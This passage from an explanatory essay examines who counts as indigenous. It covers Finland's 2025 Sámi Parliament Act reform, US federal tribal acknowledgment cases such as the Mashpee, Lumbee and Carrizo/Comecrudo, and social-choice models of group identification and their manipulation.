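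After the Human Rights Committee's decisions, the Sámi Parliament's board asked the Supreme Administrative Court in 2019 to annul 97 of its rulings. The court refused every request, according to its later consultation response. In 64 of the cases, it had admitted either a person by overall consideration or a descendant of someone admitted that way. It held that the other 33 did not involve the method the Committee had criticised.

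A's case was one of those 33, and the court had admitted A under the parent criterion. If the court assessed the evidence correctly, the Sámi Parliament had refused someone entitled to vote under the Act and later tried to have A removed. This is a good reason to keep some outside review, even though the court misused its power in other cases.

### The people left out

A language test is hardest on families that assimilated early. Näkkäläjärvi's group acknowledged that some Sámi had lost their language but kept their culture, and that too narrow a view of language disadvantaged them. The group also said that only 26 per cent of Sámi in Finland spoke Sámi as a native language and 60 per cent lived outside the homeland. The parent criterion protects families that registered in time. Those that were too ashamed or too far away to register may now struggle to prove that they were eligible.

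Suppose a family in Inari descends from people listed in the registers as fishing Lapps and has no other documentary link to the Sámi. The family stopped speaking Inari Sámi, one of three living Sámi languages in Finland, around 1850. Its members still fish in the same lake and consider themselves Sámi, but none of their parents or grandparents spoke the language as a first language, and they have no relative on the electoral roll.

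Martínez Cobo's test for individuals also requires group acceptance, so whether it would be a mistake to exclude this family depends partly on how other Inari Sámi regard it. If they have always treated the family as their own, an election committee that refuses it for lack of a speaker is probably wrong. The family's claim is much weaker if they have always regarded it as Finnish. Fishing in the same lake would not be enough, since many Finns in the north also fish.

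Näkkäläjärvi's group cited the Human Rights Committee's decision on a complaint by the Rehoboth Basters' leader, J.G.A. Diergaardt. By their account, the committee held that living in one area for 125 years had not created a distinctive culture. They thought that claims based mainly on having ancestors who lived alongside the Sámi should fail for the same reason.

Some people with old connections call themselves Forest Sámi. Merja Mattila, a spokesperson for one of their associations, told a reporter for the Pulitzer Center that she would be "totally lost" if someone took away her identity. Sámi leaders and historians have doubted some of these claims. Hannele Pokka, a member of Finland's truth and reconciliation commission on the Sámi, said that almost everyone in Lapland has some Sámi roots.

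Laura Junka-Aikio, a researcher whom the Pulitzer Center also quotes, thinks that many of these associations grew out of opposition in the 1990s to setting up a Sámi parliament. She argues that their strategy changed after the Act passed, and more people began to present themselves as Sámi. As with the Quebec groups that Leroux studied, this history suggests a strategic motive, but it does not show that Mattila is insincere or that her ancestors were not Sámi.

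The strongest legal objection to dropping the Lapp criterion came from Juha Joona, a member of a committee that prepared the reform. His dissenting opinion, *Eriävä mielipide*, argued that dropping it would conflict with the constitution's guarantee of equality and with Article 27, which forbids states to deny people in a minority the right to enjoy their culture. But Article 27 protects a person's right to enjoy Sámi culture only if that person is Sámi, and having a distant ancestor who was taxed as a Lapp does not prove this. Joona's argument is more persuasive for people who can show other connections to a Sámi community but cannot find a Sámi speaker in the generations the law counts.

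The Sámi who complained to the UN also objected to the new voters' politics. Nuorgam's group said that the rulings had let in people who were not fully committed to defending Sámi rights, and Sanila-Aikio complained that some members of the new parliament sought compromises with the Finnish state. A person's political views should have no bearing on whether they are Sámi. A herder's daughter who supports a mine because she wants a job there should not lose her vote over it. Members of a small parliament have reason to keep likely opponents off the roll, just as a mining company has reason to get supporters onto it.

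### The reform of 2025

Finland took more than a decade to change the Act. The government withdrew one bill in March 2015 because the national parliament would not accept its definition of a Sámi. A later bill, under Prime Minister Sanna Marin, failed in the Constitutional Law Committee when the Centre Party, a member of her government, joined the opposition Finns Party and National Coalition Party in blocking it. Eye on the Arctic's *Sami self-governing reform headed to Finnish Parliament* reports that the politician Riikka Purra had suggested the changes were discriminatory, but that Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman disagreed.

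The National Coalition Party then led the government that passed the reform. The national parliament approved it on 19 June 2025 by 150 votes to 27, according to the Sámi Parliament. The Sámi Parliament's own members had backed the proposal in November 2022 by 15 votes to 3, with one abstention, but the applicants they had refused could not vote for those members. The amended Act took effect on 1 August 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's notice *Reformed Act on the Sámi Parliament* (2025).

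The new Act removes the Lapp criterion and extends the language criterion by one generation, to great-grandparents. Aila still qualifies through her grandmother. A, who needed the parent criterion before, now qualifies directly through the great-grandmother. Mikko can no longer use his register entry. The woman whom the court admitted for her devotion to Sámi culture would need a native speaker among her parents, grandparents or great-grandparents. The invented Inari family still does not qualify, but a family that gave up the language two generations later probably could.

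Critics disagree about whether the reform is too strict or too generous. MPs who opposed it objected that it would exclude some people. The Saami Council's *Statement on the Reform of the Sámi Parliament Act* supported removing the Lapp criterion but opposed extending the language criterion to great-grandparents, because a great-grandparent's language does not ensure a living connection to the culture. The council is right that one speaker among eight great-grandparents is weak evidence of how a person lives today. Still, the extension will help some families that lost the language through assimilation, and a claim about a great-grandparent is usually easier to check than the strength of someone's feelings.

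The reform also limits the roll to determining who may vote and stand for election, according to Eye on the Arctic's *Finland’s Sámi Parliament Act reform clears key hurdle*. Someone like Mattila can therefore fail the test without being legally declared non-Sámi. People may still treat the roll as a list of Sámi, because no other list has the same authority.

An independent board now hears appeals in place of the Sámi Parliament's own Executive Board, and the Supreme Administrative Court hears a case only if it grants leave. This is a sensible compromise, because members of the parliament no longer judge appeals from people who might vote against them, and an applicant like A can still ask for outside review. How valuable that review is will depend on whether the court enforces the criteria or finds a new way to avoid applying them.

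The new test resembles Norway's. Faktalavvu's *A Small Guide to the Sámi Definition in Finland* (2018), which takes the Sámi Parliament's side, reports that Norway and Sweden define Sámi voters by language and have no Lapp criterion. Before the reform, Mikko could use his register entry to argue for a vote in Finland, but he could not have made that argument if he had moved to Norway. According to the Saami Council, the extension to great-grandparents came from negotiations on a Nordic Sámi convention, which aimed to bring the three countries' electoral systems closer together. The Sámi are the same people on both sides of the border, but each country's law still determines who can vote for its Sámi parliament.

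By late 2026 the reform's visible effects were mainly on the Sámi Parliament's relations with the state. The authorities must now negotiate with the Sámi Parliament with the aim of reaching agreement or obtaining its consent, though Finland's Human Rights Centre notes that this does not amount to a veto (Ihmisoikeuskeskus, 2025). In June 2026 the Sámi Parliament submitted its first annual report directly to the national parliament instead of the government (Uusitalo, 2026, *Kun tuki loppui, se näkyi heti meillä*). The Sámi Parliament used the report to ask for a replacement for an adult education allowance that had helped people study Sámi languages.

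The racial discrimination committee welcomed the reform in August 2026, according to *UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination issues recommendations to Finland* (Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland, 2026). It also urged Finland not to take decisions affecting the Sámi without their free, prior and informed consent, which the new duty to negotiate does not require. Finland has still not ratified ILO Convention 169. *Adlercreutz* (2026), a November press release from the Swedish People's Party (RKP), which is in the government, calls on Finland to ratify the convention in cooperation with the Sámi.

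The effect on the electorate should become clearer at the next regular election, due in 2027 on the four-year cycle. Critics of the bill had warned that it could remove people already on the roll. Those the court admitted by overall consideration are most at risk of removal, because many of them never met an objective criterion.

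## Federal acknowledgment of tribes in the United States

A group that wants the United States government to acknowledge it as an Indian tribe has to document more than a century of its own social and political life. By contrast, under Finland's new law, an applicant for the Sámi roll can qualify if one great-grandparent was a native Sámi speaker.

A federally recognised tribe has a government-to-government relationship with the United States. It governs itself, has limited immunity from lawsuits and qualifies for federal health, housing and education programmes. The government can also hold land in trust for it, which exempts the land from state and local taxes and zoning laws. *The Federal Recognition of Tribes* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, counts 575 such tribes. A group can gain recognition through an act of Congress or a procedure at the Department of the Interior.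 Courts could in principle recognise a tribe too, but now generally decline because they regard recognition as a political question.

Only 18 of the 575 federally recognised tribes gained that status through the Interior Department's procedure. Most of the others owe it to treaties, statutes or earlier dealings with the government. A group that petitions today therefore has to prove things about itself that most recognised tribes never had to.

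### The seven criteria

The Department of the Interior created its procedure for acknowledging tribes, known as Part 83 after its place in the federal regulations, in 1978. Staff at the Office of Federal Acknowledgment evaluate each petition, and the Assistant Secretary for Indian Affairs makes the final decision. The current rules, published in the eCFR as *Procedures for Federal Acknowledgment of Indian Tribes*, set seven criteria. A group normally has to meet all of them, though one that the government acknowledged in the past has less to prove.

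| Criterion | What must be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Observers or the group itself have identified it as an American Indian entity since 1900 | Government records, scholarship, newspapers, dealings with tribes, the group's own statements |
| Community | The group has been a distinct community since 1900 | Marriages within the group, shared work and ritual, discrimination by outsiders |
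| Political authority | The group has influenced its members as an autonomous body since 1900 | Leaders, settlement of disputes, control of land, wide involvement in decisions |
| Governing document | The group has rules on membership and government | A constitution or a written statement |
| Descent | Members descend from a historical tribe, or from several that combined | Federal tribal rolls, church and school records, elders' affidavits |
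| Unique membership | Most members do not belong to a recognised tribe | Membership lists |
| No termination | Congress has not ended or forbidden the federal relationship | The department does this research itself |

The group's own view of itself is one of seven listed kinds of evidence for the first criterion, though the department added it only in 2015. A collective identity that has lasted more than fifty years also counts as evidence of community, but a group's beliefs about itself cannot prove descent.

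The staff require only evidence that makes the relevant facts reasonably likely, and they accept gaps as long as neither the community nor its leadership was substantially interrupted. Some findings satisfy two criteria at once. If at least half the members at a given time had married other members, the group has proved both community and political authority for that time. The Osk, who have lived together on one lakeshore for generations, would probably pass easily.

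Internal conflict over a group's goals or policies can help its petition, because Part 83 treats such conflict as evidence of political activity. Kenya, by contrast, cited the Ogiek's differing views against them. Part 83's approach is more sensible, since people rarely fight over the decisions of a body that has no influence on them.

The rules exclude organisations formed in recent times, so Dana's Lakeshore Nation would fail immediately. They also exclude groups that split from a recognised tribe, unless they can show they have been politically autonomous since 1900. Another criterion excludes tribes whose recognition Congress has terminated, regardless of whether the group is a people. In the 1950s and 1960s Congress ended the recognition of about 109 tribes to absorb their members into the general population. Only Congress can restore a terminated tribe's status, so even one with perfect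 records cannot use Part 83.

### How long petitions take and how many succeed

Before reviewing a petition, the staff publish it, invite comments for 120 days and notify the state, the county and any recognised tribe that may have an interest, a step that the Working Group in Geneva lacked. The rules then allow two six-month periods for the review. In the first, the staff check the governing document, descent, unique membership and termination, and in the second they examine the other three criteria. Time spent waiting for the petitioner does not count towards either period.

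A petition can take decades. The Piro/Manso/Tiwa Indian Tribe of New Mexico has petition number 5, and the Bureau of Indian Affairs, which manages federal relations with tribes, still lists it in the first phase. Part of the delay comes from the petitioner, which has no deadline for answering the staff's comments. Petitioners also have to do their own research, which for a large group means tracing the ancestry of thousands of people and searching more than a century of local records. Juan Mancias, the chairman of a Texas group discussed later in this section, says a petition would cost millions of dollars.

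The department has revised the rules several times. A 1994 revision reduced the burden of proof for previously acknowledged groups. In 2015 the department introduced the two phases and stopped requiring evidence of community and political authority from before 1900. Until 2025 a rejected group could not apply again. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Federal Acknowledgment of American Indian Tribes* (2025) opened a limited period for second petitions after rejected groups had gone to court. According to the Department of the Interior's *Supporting Statement A* (2024), a group must make a plausible case that new evidence or changed rules would reverse the result. Three groups had asked for permission to petition again by March 2026.

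The department has approved 18 petitions and denied 34, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Petitions Resolved* gives the same totals, but its list of denials differs slightly. It includes the Little Shell Tribe of Montana, which Congress later recognised, and omits the Duwamish of Washington state, whom the Research Service includes. Together the two lists contain 35 rejected groups, so about one petitioner in three has succeeded. The last to succeed was the Pamunkey tribe of Virginia, in 2015.

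The Research Service lists 34 denials, 28 of them for failing at least two criteria. Many of these 28 groups were probably not tribes in any sense the rules could accept. The six groups that failed only one criterion are more likely to have been wrongly excluded, although a single failure can be decisive if the criterion is descent.

Requiring tribes to meet every criterion makes some wrongful exclusions likely. Suppose a genuine tribe has a 95 per cent chance of proving each of the six criteria it must document, and that these chances are independent. It would then have only about a 74 per cent chance of proving all six. The real failure rate is probably lower, because the same evidence often supports several criteria. Still, a tribe cannot make up for weak evidence on one criterion with strong evidence on another.

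### The Mashpee, rejected in 1978 and acknowledged in 2007

The Mashpee Wampanoag of Cape Cod, Massachusetts, had their tribal status judged twice, with opposite results. In August 1976 their council sued for about 16,000 acres, roughly three-quarters of the town of Mashpee. They relied on a federal law, first passed in 1790, that invalidated sales of tribal land made without federal approval. The law protected only tribes, so the federal court in Boston first asked a jury whether the Mashpee were a tribe.

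The trial lasted about forty days. Following an old Supreme Court case, the judge defined a tribe as a body of Indians of the same or a similar race, united in a community under one leadership or government and living in a particular territory. In January 1978 the jury found that the Mashpee were a tribe in 1834, when Massachusetts made their land a self-governing district, and in 1842, when it divided much of that land among individual owners. The jury found that they were not a tribe in 1790; in 1869, when the state lifted restrictions on selling the land; in 1870, when it made the district an ordinary town; or in 1976, when they sued. The judge dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1979.

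Taken literally, the jury's answers describe a tribe that formed after 1790 and disappeared before 1869. But the Mashpee had the burden of proof, so the "no" for 1790 could simply mean that they had not produced enough evidence about that year.

The Mashpee had told the Department of the Interior in 1975 that they would petition, and the department acknowledged them in 2007. Its criteria required a community and political leadership without substantial interruption, so the decision implies that the Mashpee had both in 1976. The jury and the department used different definitions and standards of proof, and each may have applied its own correctly. On the facts, the department's finding is more credible because its staff could study marriages, households and leaders over several years, while the jurors had to choose between opposing expert witnesses within a few months. The acknowledgment did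 not overturn the verdict or return the land for which the Mashpee had sued.

### How dispossession destroys the evidence

Massachusetts had by law broken up the Mashpee's common land and replaced their district with an ordinary town. At the trial, the town's lawyers could then present the Mashpee's life under private ownership and town government as evidence that they had assimilated. A group that loses its land also loses the records that describe it as a group, such as shared leases, reservation censuses and official reports about its leaders.

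A state can also destroy the evidence without taking any land. Virginia's Racial Integrity Act of 1924 allowed official records to classify people only as "white" or "colored". Clerks who followed the law stopped recording families as Indian, even though those families still lived in the same homes among the same relatives. Several groups in Virginia later struggled to prove that others had continued to identify them as Indian. The Pamunkey succeeded in part because they had a reservation that the state had recognised since colonial times. Six other Virginia tribes obtained recognition from Congress in 2018 instead. In California, federal negotiators signed treaties in the 1850s that the Senate never ratified, which left many groups without a treaty or a reservation to cite.

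The rules make some allowance for these losses. The staff must take account of periods for which evidence is demonstrably limited, and they accept any suitable evidence. Discrimination by outsiders and the placement of a group's children in Indian boarding schools both count towards proof of community. This partly answers the objection that Martínez Cobo's continuity test is hardest on the peoples who suffered most.

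But a lenient standard cannot replace missing documents. Virginia's statute at least explains the gap in the state's records, while a family that kept quiet out of fear may have no document showing why. The 1900 starting date also helps less than it might, because Virginia's law and much of the boarding-school era came later.

### The Lumbee and the route through Congress

North Carolina has recognised the Lumbee, a community in the south-east of the state, since 1885. They first petitioned Congress in 1888 (Delia, 2026, *The Lumbee Tribe is finally federally recognized*). In 1956 Congress recognised them by name but denied them the services and benefits that normally come with recognition. In 1989 the Interior Department's lawyers concluded that the 1956 law also barred them from seeking acknowledgment under Part 83, and the department did not reverse that view until 2016. So for 27 years,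 Congress was their only realistic route to full recognition. Recognition bills passed the House of Representatives nine times from 1974 but failed in the Senate (North Carolina Governor's Office, *Governor Stein Celebrates Federal Recognition of the Lumbee Tribe*).

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, also in North Carolina, led the opposition, with support from other recognised tribes. They argued that the Lumbee had not shown descent from any particular historical tribe and had changed their account of their origins, having once called themselves Croatan and later Cherokee. The opponents wanted the department's experts to decide. The Eastern Band also had an interest in the outcome, because it runs casinos and newly recognised tribes may open their own.

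The Lumbee have strong evidence of community and identification. A state statute from 1885 and a petition from 1888 show that people regarded them as Indian long before any modern federal programme could have given them a reason to claim that identity. They still had something to gain, since the 1885 law gave them their own schools in a segregated state. Descent is harder to prove because their ancestors probably came from several peoples. Part 83 allows for that if the peoples combined into one political body, but the Lumbee would have had to document that this had happened.

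Congress recognised the Lumbee in December 2025 through a provision in the annual defence bill, without settling the question of their history. Donald Trump had promised recognition during his 2024 campaign, in which he won Robeson County, the centre of the Lumbee's territory, with 63 per cent of the vote. Native News Online put the bill at 3,086 pages. The House passed it by 312 votes to 112, as North State Journal's *Lumbee poised for federal recognition* (2025) reports, and Trump signed it on 18 December. The votes are weak evidence of what members thought of Lumbee history, because members were voting on a military budget of about 900 billion dollars. The White House's *CONGRESSIONAL BILL S. 1071 SIGNED INTO LAW* (2025) summarises the act without mentioning the tribe.

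In January 2026 the Interior Department added the Lumbee to its list of federally recognized tribes as the 575th tribe. Its announcement, in The Cherokee One Feather's *Lumbee Tribe added to official list of Federally Recognized Tribes* (2026), referred to a "long and well-documented history of tribal governance", but the department had never ruled on that history under its own criteria. According to Laurinburg Exchange's *What's next for the Lumbee Tribe after federal recognition?*, the tribe's leaders agreed to a three-year delay before members become eligible for benefits, which is about how long preparations normally take.

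Congress can correct a wrongful exclusion, as it may have done for the Little Shell, and can help tribes whose records a state has destroyed. It can also recognise a group that would fail every test, and it need not publish findings for others to check. Politicians have more reason to help large groups than small ones. The Lumbee have about 68,000 members in a state that both parties try to win, while a people of 900 like the Osk would have few votes. By March 2026, seven other groups had recognition bills before Congress.

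The department has also sometimes bypassed the seven criteria. Over several administrations, it added a few tribes to its list by "reaffirming" their status, usually to correct what it considered earlier mistakes. Its inspector general said in 2013 that neither law nor regulation defined this process.

### The Carrizo/Comecrudo Tribe of Texas

A group can also gain money and influence as an Indigenous people without any government's recognition. Neither the federal government nor the state recognises the Carrizo/Comecrudo Tribe of Texas. In an August 2026 investigation for the environmental news site Grist, Tristan Ahtone found that the group had raised more than 5 million dollars since 2019, mostly from environmental and social-justice funders.

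Juan Mancias, its chairman, became known in 2017, when Rainforest Action Network, the Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth France helped bring him to Paris, where he campaigned against French banks that financed gas projects in South Texas. The banks later withdrew from the projects. The Sierra Club has since given the group nearly $200,000 and supported it in court. In 2022 World Monuments Fund, which protects cultural sites, cited "overwhelming historical evidence" of the group's connection to South Texas.

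Mancias says that his grandfather, a chief, led 29 families to the Texas Panhandle in the 1940s, where they passed as Mexican farmworkers while his own family secretly kept its identity. He traces his ancestry to the survivor of an 1801 massacre. His evidence is an 1871 railway survey report in which the survivor supposedly testified. He says he found the report in the archives of the Texas Railroad Commission.

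Ahtone searched the state archives and found no such report. The version Mancias has quoted refers to two counties that did not exist in 1871. No railway reached the area until almost a decade later, and the commission was not created until 1891. Mancias has given several dates for finding the report, from the late 1980s to 2005. Family records showed at least three Indigenous ancestors, born in Mexico between about 1770 and 1800, but they were on his mother's side, and his claim depends on his father's. They also probably came from mountains outside the Carrizo/Comecrudo's historic territory.

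Mancias told the reporter, "I didn't make it up." He did not supply the report, citing technical problems, and suggested officials might have altered it or removed it from public view. He rejects federal recognition as a colonial procedure, though he notified the government in 1998 that he intended to petition and updated the paperwork in 2016. He did not respond to a detailed list of findings. His daughter Christa, the group's secretary, had earlier told Cultural Survival, an Indigenous-rights organisation, that she was told at school that she was Mexican and that all the Indians had died.

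Her experience plausibly explains why a family might have kept quiet and left few records, but not why a document names the wrong counties. Those errors count against the claim much more than missing records do, although the investigation did not establish who wrote the text or whether an original ever existed.

The findings about Mancias's ancestry also cannot settle the status of the whole group. The Texas Observer had earlier described its members as families with differing claims to Indigenous roots, and some may have better evidence than he does. Mancias would not give Ahtone a full list of the 29 families. By his figures, the group had 17,000 members in 2017, 2,500 in 2021 and 30,000 in 2026. A Part 83 petition would have required a certified list of every member's name, birth date and address.

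Ahtone is less reliable on the law. He writes that the United Nations, like the federal government, requires proof of continuous political authority. The UN Declaration has no such test, and Martínez Cobo's definition allowed a people to show continuity through ancestry or language. The UN Environment Programme told him that it respects self-identification and does not check claims to ancestry when it accredits organisations.

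Several funders said that they had supported the group's campaigns, not its identity. This is a good answer for funding a protest, because anyone may oppose a gas terminal, but it works less well for Indigenous land projects. The Andrew W. Mellon Foundation awarded the group $1.2 million to buy land for a community centre and a land trust, though most of the grant was rescinded after the purchase fell through. The Equation Campaign, another funder, argued that a tribe's power to determine its own membership is part of its sovereignty, which is true but does not establish that this group is a tribe.

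Identity matters most when someone speaks for Indigenous peoples in general. The Society of Native Nations, the group's closest ally, is also accredited to the UN Environment Programme. The society's leader, Frankie Orona, co-chairs the body through which Indigenous organisations take part in the programme's negotiations. That body's guidelines recommend taking complaints to the co-chairs first, but the programme said a complainant could bypass Orona. Andrea Carmen, who directs the International Indian Treaty Council, pointed to a deeper limit of peer challenge, telling Ahtone that "none of us know everybody".

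### Which errors do more harm

A group whose main evidence was a report that nobody could find would probably fail under Part 83. Errors in the process are more likely to be wrongful rejections and long delays, which fall on groups with damaged records or little money for research. A tribe that the department wrongly rejects can go without federal health care and authority over its land for generations, and until 2025 it could not petition again.

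Accepting claims unchecked spares such groups the expense of proof, but it also lets in false claimants, which harms other Indigenous peoples. Ahtone reports that three groups falsely claiming to be Cherokee tribes obtained 300 million dollars in federal contracts, sixty times what the Carrizo/Comecrudo raised. The harm in the Texas case is harder to measure, since he does not identify a recognised tribe that lost a particular grant to the group. He contrasts the group's quick purchase of about 23 acres with the decades that recognised tribes can wait for trust land. But any organisation can buy land on the open market, and the group's land, unlike trust land, remains subject to local taxes and zoning.

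A wrongful exclusion by the federal government usually does more harm than a single mistaken grant, but a false claimant who represents Indigenous peoples in treaty negotiations may do more harm than either. A foundation can reduce the risk without seven criteria or a staff of genealogists. For example, the foundation that paid for land Mancias described as ancestral could first have asked him for a copy of the 1871 report.

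## Formal models of who decides membership

Economists and philosophers have studied a version of the problem in which the only evidence is what people say about themselves and one another. It has no equivalent of the Texas archives, which a reporter could search for the document behind Juan Mancias's claim. In Kasher and Rubinstein's *On the Question "Who Is a J?"* (1997), everyone in a society says whether each person, themselves included, is a "J", and a rule turns the answers into one list of Js. Kasher and Rubinstein had practical cases in mind. Someone has to decide who is a Jew under Israel's Law of Return, which lets Jews naturalise, and who is a Sikh if Sikhs are to be the legal guardians of certain temples.

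The model determines who belongs to a group and assumes that the group exists. It can also describe peer challenge, if the "persons" are groups with opinions about which of the others are Indigenous peoples. Real membership rules usually require more than opinions. Eligibility for the Sámi roll in Finland, for example, depends partly on what language a great-grandparent spoke. The model leaves out such evidence, so it can show how much vouching alone can achieve.

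### The axioms behind self-identification

Kasher and Rubinstein listed properties, called axioms, that a reasonable rule might have, and asked which rules have all of them:

- Consensus: a person whom everyone names is a member, and a person whom nobody names is not.
- Symmetry: two people get the same result if they say the same things and others say the same things about them.
- Monotonicity: gaining a vote never costs a member his place, and losing one never gets a non-member in.
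- Independence: whether a person is a member depends only on what people say about him and on which other people are members.
- The liberal principle: if anyone considers himself a member, the group cannot be empty, and if anyone considers himself a non-member, the group cannot include everyone.

The only rule that satisfies all five axioms is pure self-identification, under which a person is a member if and only if he says he is. Kasher and Rubinstein thought the result needed all five. Sung and Dimitrov later proved, in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who is a J?"*, that symmetry, independence and the liberal principle are enough.

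*Alternative Axioms in Group Identification Problems* (Fioravanti and Tohmé, 2019) uses a stricter form of independence, under which only opinions about a person affect whether that person is admitted. This makes the proof short. Suppose each of 100 people names himself and nobody else. Their positions are identical, so symmetry requires the rule to admit all of them or none. The liberal principle forbids admitting none, so all 100 get in, each on his own vote alone. Independence then means that one's own vote is enough whatever people say about anyone else, and monotonicity means that extra votes do no harm. Everyone who claims membership therefore gets in. The same argument in reverse, with 100 people who each name everyone except themselves, shows that everyone who denies membership stays out.

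The liberal principle is the axiom that forces the rule to accept a claim nobody else supports. Suppose Dana calls herself Osk, and nobody in her town, including Dana, calls anyone else Osk. The principle requires at least one Osk in the town, and by consensus it can only be Dana. This would make sense for a political movement, but a town can have no Osk in it, whatever Dana believes. Kasher and Rubinstein similarly thought fairness might require some such principle for political groups but not for professional ones. They also warned that their theorem does not necessarily support self-identification, and invited anyone who dislikes the result to find the axiom he disagrees with. For a people defined partly by its past, the axiom to reject is the liberal principle.

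Self-identification also follows from other axioms. Miller, in *Separation of Decisions in Group Identification*, derives it from the requirement that two questions, such as who is Osk and who is a fisher, give the same list whether they are combined before or after the vote. Samet and Schmeidler (1998), in *Between Liberalism and Democracy*, started from collective self-determination, with Hobbits as their example. Once a rule has established who the Hobbits are, a change in what non-Hobbits say about them should not alter the result. They combined this with monotonicity, independence and the requirement that asking who is a Hobbit and who is not give consistent answers. Only self-identification met all these conditions, so they concluded that a collective's right to define itself reduces to each individual's right to define himself as part of it.

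That conclusion conflicts with Martínez Cobo's view that communities should decide who belongs to them. But it depends on the independence condition, which the Osk council's procedure violates. Whether Dana is Osk depends on who else is Osk, as well as on what the council says about her, because who else is Osk determines who may sit on the council. Samet and Schmeidler acknowledged that the independence condition is inconsistent with letting some people judge the rest. Their theorem gives a people a reason to abandon group acceptance only if that people has a reason to want the condition.

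Under different assumptions, the axioms can lead to dictatorship, in which one fixed person's list decides. Suppose each voter's list must include someone and leave someone out, and so must the final list. Saporiti (2011), in *A Proof for 'Who is a J' Impossibility Theorem*, gives a direct proof that only dictatorships then satisfy consensus and strict independence. Majority voting can break the last requirement. If three people each name a different pair from among themselves, everyone gets two votes and the majority admits all three, although each voter thought someone should be left out.

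Kasher and Rubinstein also considered sorting a whole society into groups, which resembles the dispute over whether the Inughuit and other Greenlanders are one people or two. Suppose an Osk from the north shore thinks all Osk are one people, one from the middle groups only the north and middle together, and one from the south groups only the middle and south together. By majority, the middle belongs with both the north and the south, but the north does not belong with the south, which is inconsistent. Only oligarchies satisfy both consensus and independence here. In an oligarchy, two individuals belong together if and only if every member of a fixed inner circle thinks so, but the theorem does not determine who should be in that circle.

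Membership could also be a matter of degree, which overcomes some of the main impossibility results, according to *Fuzzy Group Identification Problems* (Fioravanti and Tohmé, 2019). Degrees of membership might suit a census of ancestry but not a Sámi election, in which a person either has a vote or does not.

### How many people must vouch

*Between liberalism and democracy* (Samet and Schmeidler 2003) develops the consent rules, which lie between self-identification and majority rule. Such a rule has two thresholds, s and t. A person who claims membership is admitted if at least s people, including himself, say he is a member. A person who denies membership is left out if at least t people, including himself, say he is not. When both thresholds are 1, the rule is self-identification. Fioravanti and Tohmé point out that, at the other extremes, a rule can require everyone's agreement or admit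 anyone whom a single person names.

The threshold t matters more for freedom to leave than for false claims. If t is 2, a man who says he is not Osk is still counted as Osk when everybody else says he is. Martínez Cobo's test for individuals requires both the person's own claim and acceptance by the group, so it is closer to a rule with t at 1 and s above 1. But a consent rule counts votes from anyone, not just from the group.

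The thresholds s and t cannot both be high, because monotonicity requires that s + t be at most n + 2 in a society of n people. To see why, suppose that n is 100, both thresholds are 60, and 49 other people say a particular man is a member. If he claims membership, he has only 50 votes, including his own, and is excluded. If he denies it, only 51 people say he is not a member, which is too few to exclude him, so he becomes a member.

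False claimants can exploit a more serious weakness by cooperating. Suppose that, among 100 people, the 10 members of a real community all name each other, including themselves, and nobody else. A bloc of 15 impostors does the same, and the other 75 people name nobody. Each real member then has 10 votes and each impostor has 15.

| Threshold s | Real community (10) | Impostor bloc (15) |
|---|---|---|
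| 1 to 10 | Enters | Enters |
| 11 to 15 | Stays out | Enters |
| 16 or more | Stays out | Stays out |

No value of the threshold s admits only the community's members. Raising s from 10 to 11 to stop fraud would exclude everyone with a true claim without excluding anyone with a false one. Members can say that the others are impostors, but this rule gives their refusal to vouch no more weight than a stranger's.

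Honest neighbours would help. If six of the other 75 people know the community and vouch for its members, each member has 16 votes, and a threshold of 16 separates them from the impostors. The Ogiek had such neighbours in the Maasai, Kipsigis and Nandi. But the rule gives an informed neighbour and a recruited friend equal weight, so the impostors can still get in by finding one friend who names them all.

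### Starting from a trusted core

A rule can instead count only the opinions of existing members, which requires some initial members. Kasher's own proposal starts with the people whom everyone in the society names as members. It adds everyone whom at least one of them names, then everyone whom a newcomer names, until the list stops growing. A variant starts with everyone who names themselves.

Neither version solves the impostor problem. Nobody in the example has all 100 votes, so Kasher's rule admits no one. All 25 claimants name themselves, so the variant admits both groups. Junker (2022) notes in *Broadening the Complexity-theoretic Analysis of Manipulative Attacks in Group Identification* that rules of this kind often produce either an empty group or a very large one.

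The result changes if the starting core comes from another source. Suppose the core is one woman whom an old parish register lists as a member of the real community. She names the other nine members, they name nobody new, and the final list contains only those ten people. The impostors' larger number no longer helps them, because no member vouches for them. If the core were one of the impostors, the same opinions and the same rule would admit all 15 impostors and leave the community out.

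Even if the core is right, a single member of the community who vouches for one impostor, by mistake or for money, lets in that impostor and, through him, the other 14. Kasher and Rubinstein described a stricter rule, under which a newcomer must claim membership and everyone already admitted must agree. Junker points out that, on one reading, such a list can grow only once, because anyone the core did not accept at the first step still lacks its full agreement at every later one. The core's members then decide who else gets in, and any one of them can keep a cousin out for life because of a quarrel.

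A safer rule would start with three trusted people and require any three existing members to vouch for a newcomer. Two corrupt members could not admit an impostor. The cousin would wait only one round, until the other newcomers could vouch for her. Three corrupt members could still let in the whole bloc, so a large community might want to require more than three.

None of this determines who should choose the core. Kasher and Rubinstein admitted that it was difficult to justify starting with the people everyone names rather than those who name themselves. The participants' opinions cannot settle the choice, because the same opinions produce different groups from different cores, so someone has to bring in outside evidence or authority. Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami would in effect use the members enrolled under four land-claims agreements as the core, which shuts out new claimants. Records from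 before membership had any value, such as the trading-post journals and the 1846 survey in the *Powley* case, are usually a better source. But where a state stopped recording families as Indian, as Virginia did, its clerks have already influenced who can be in the core.

### What manipulation research does and does not protect

Some of these rules are strategy-proof, meaning that they give participants no reason to misstate their preferences. Cho and Saporiti include the consent rules in a family with this property. It is weaker than it sounds, because in Samet and Schmeidler's account a sincere voter names the group he most wants, which may not be the group he believes to be genuine. The 15 impostors are sincere in this sense because they want one another admitted and say so.

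Other research examines outsiders who tamper with the process. *How hard is it to control a group?* (Yang and Dimitrov, 2016) considers an outsider who wants particular people admitted and can add or delete participants. *Fine-Grained View on Bribery for Group Identification* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2020) studies how many people the outsider would have to bribe to change their answers. In *Microbribery in Group Identification* (Erdélyi and Yang, 2020), the outsider changes single answers rather than all of a person's answers. The table gives the main results for getting people admitted, as collected in *Manipulative Attacks and Group Identification* (Junker, 2022).

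| Rule | Adding people | Deleting people | Bribing whole persons | Buying single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | Impossible | Impossible | Easy | Easy |
| Consent rule, s at least 2, t = 1 | Hard | Impossible | Hard | Easy |
| Growth from people everyone names | Hard | Easy | Easy | Hard |
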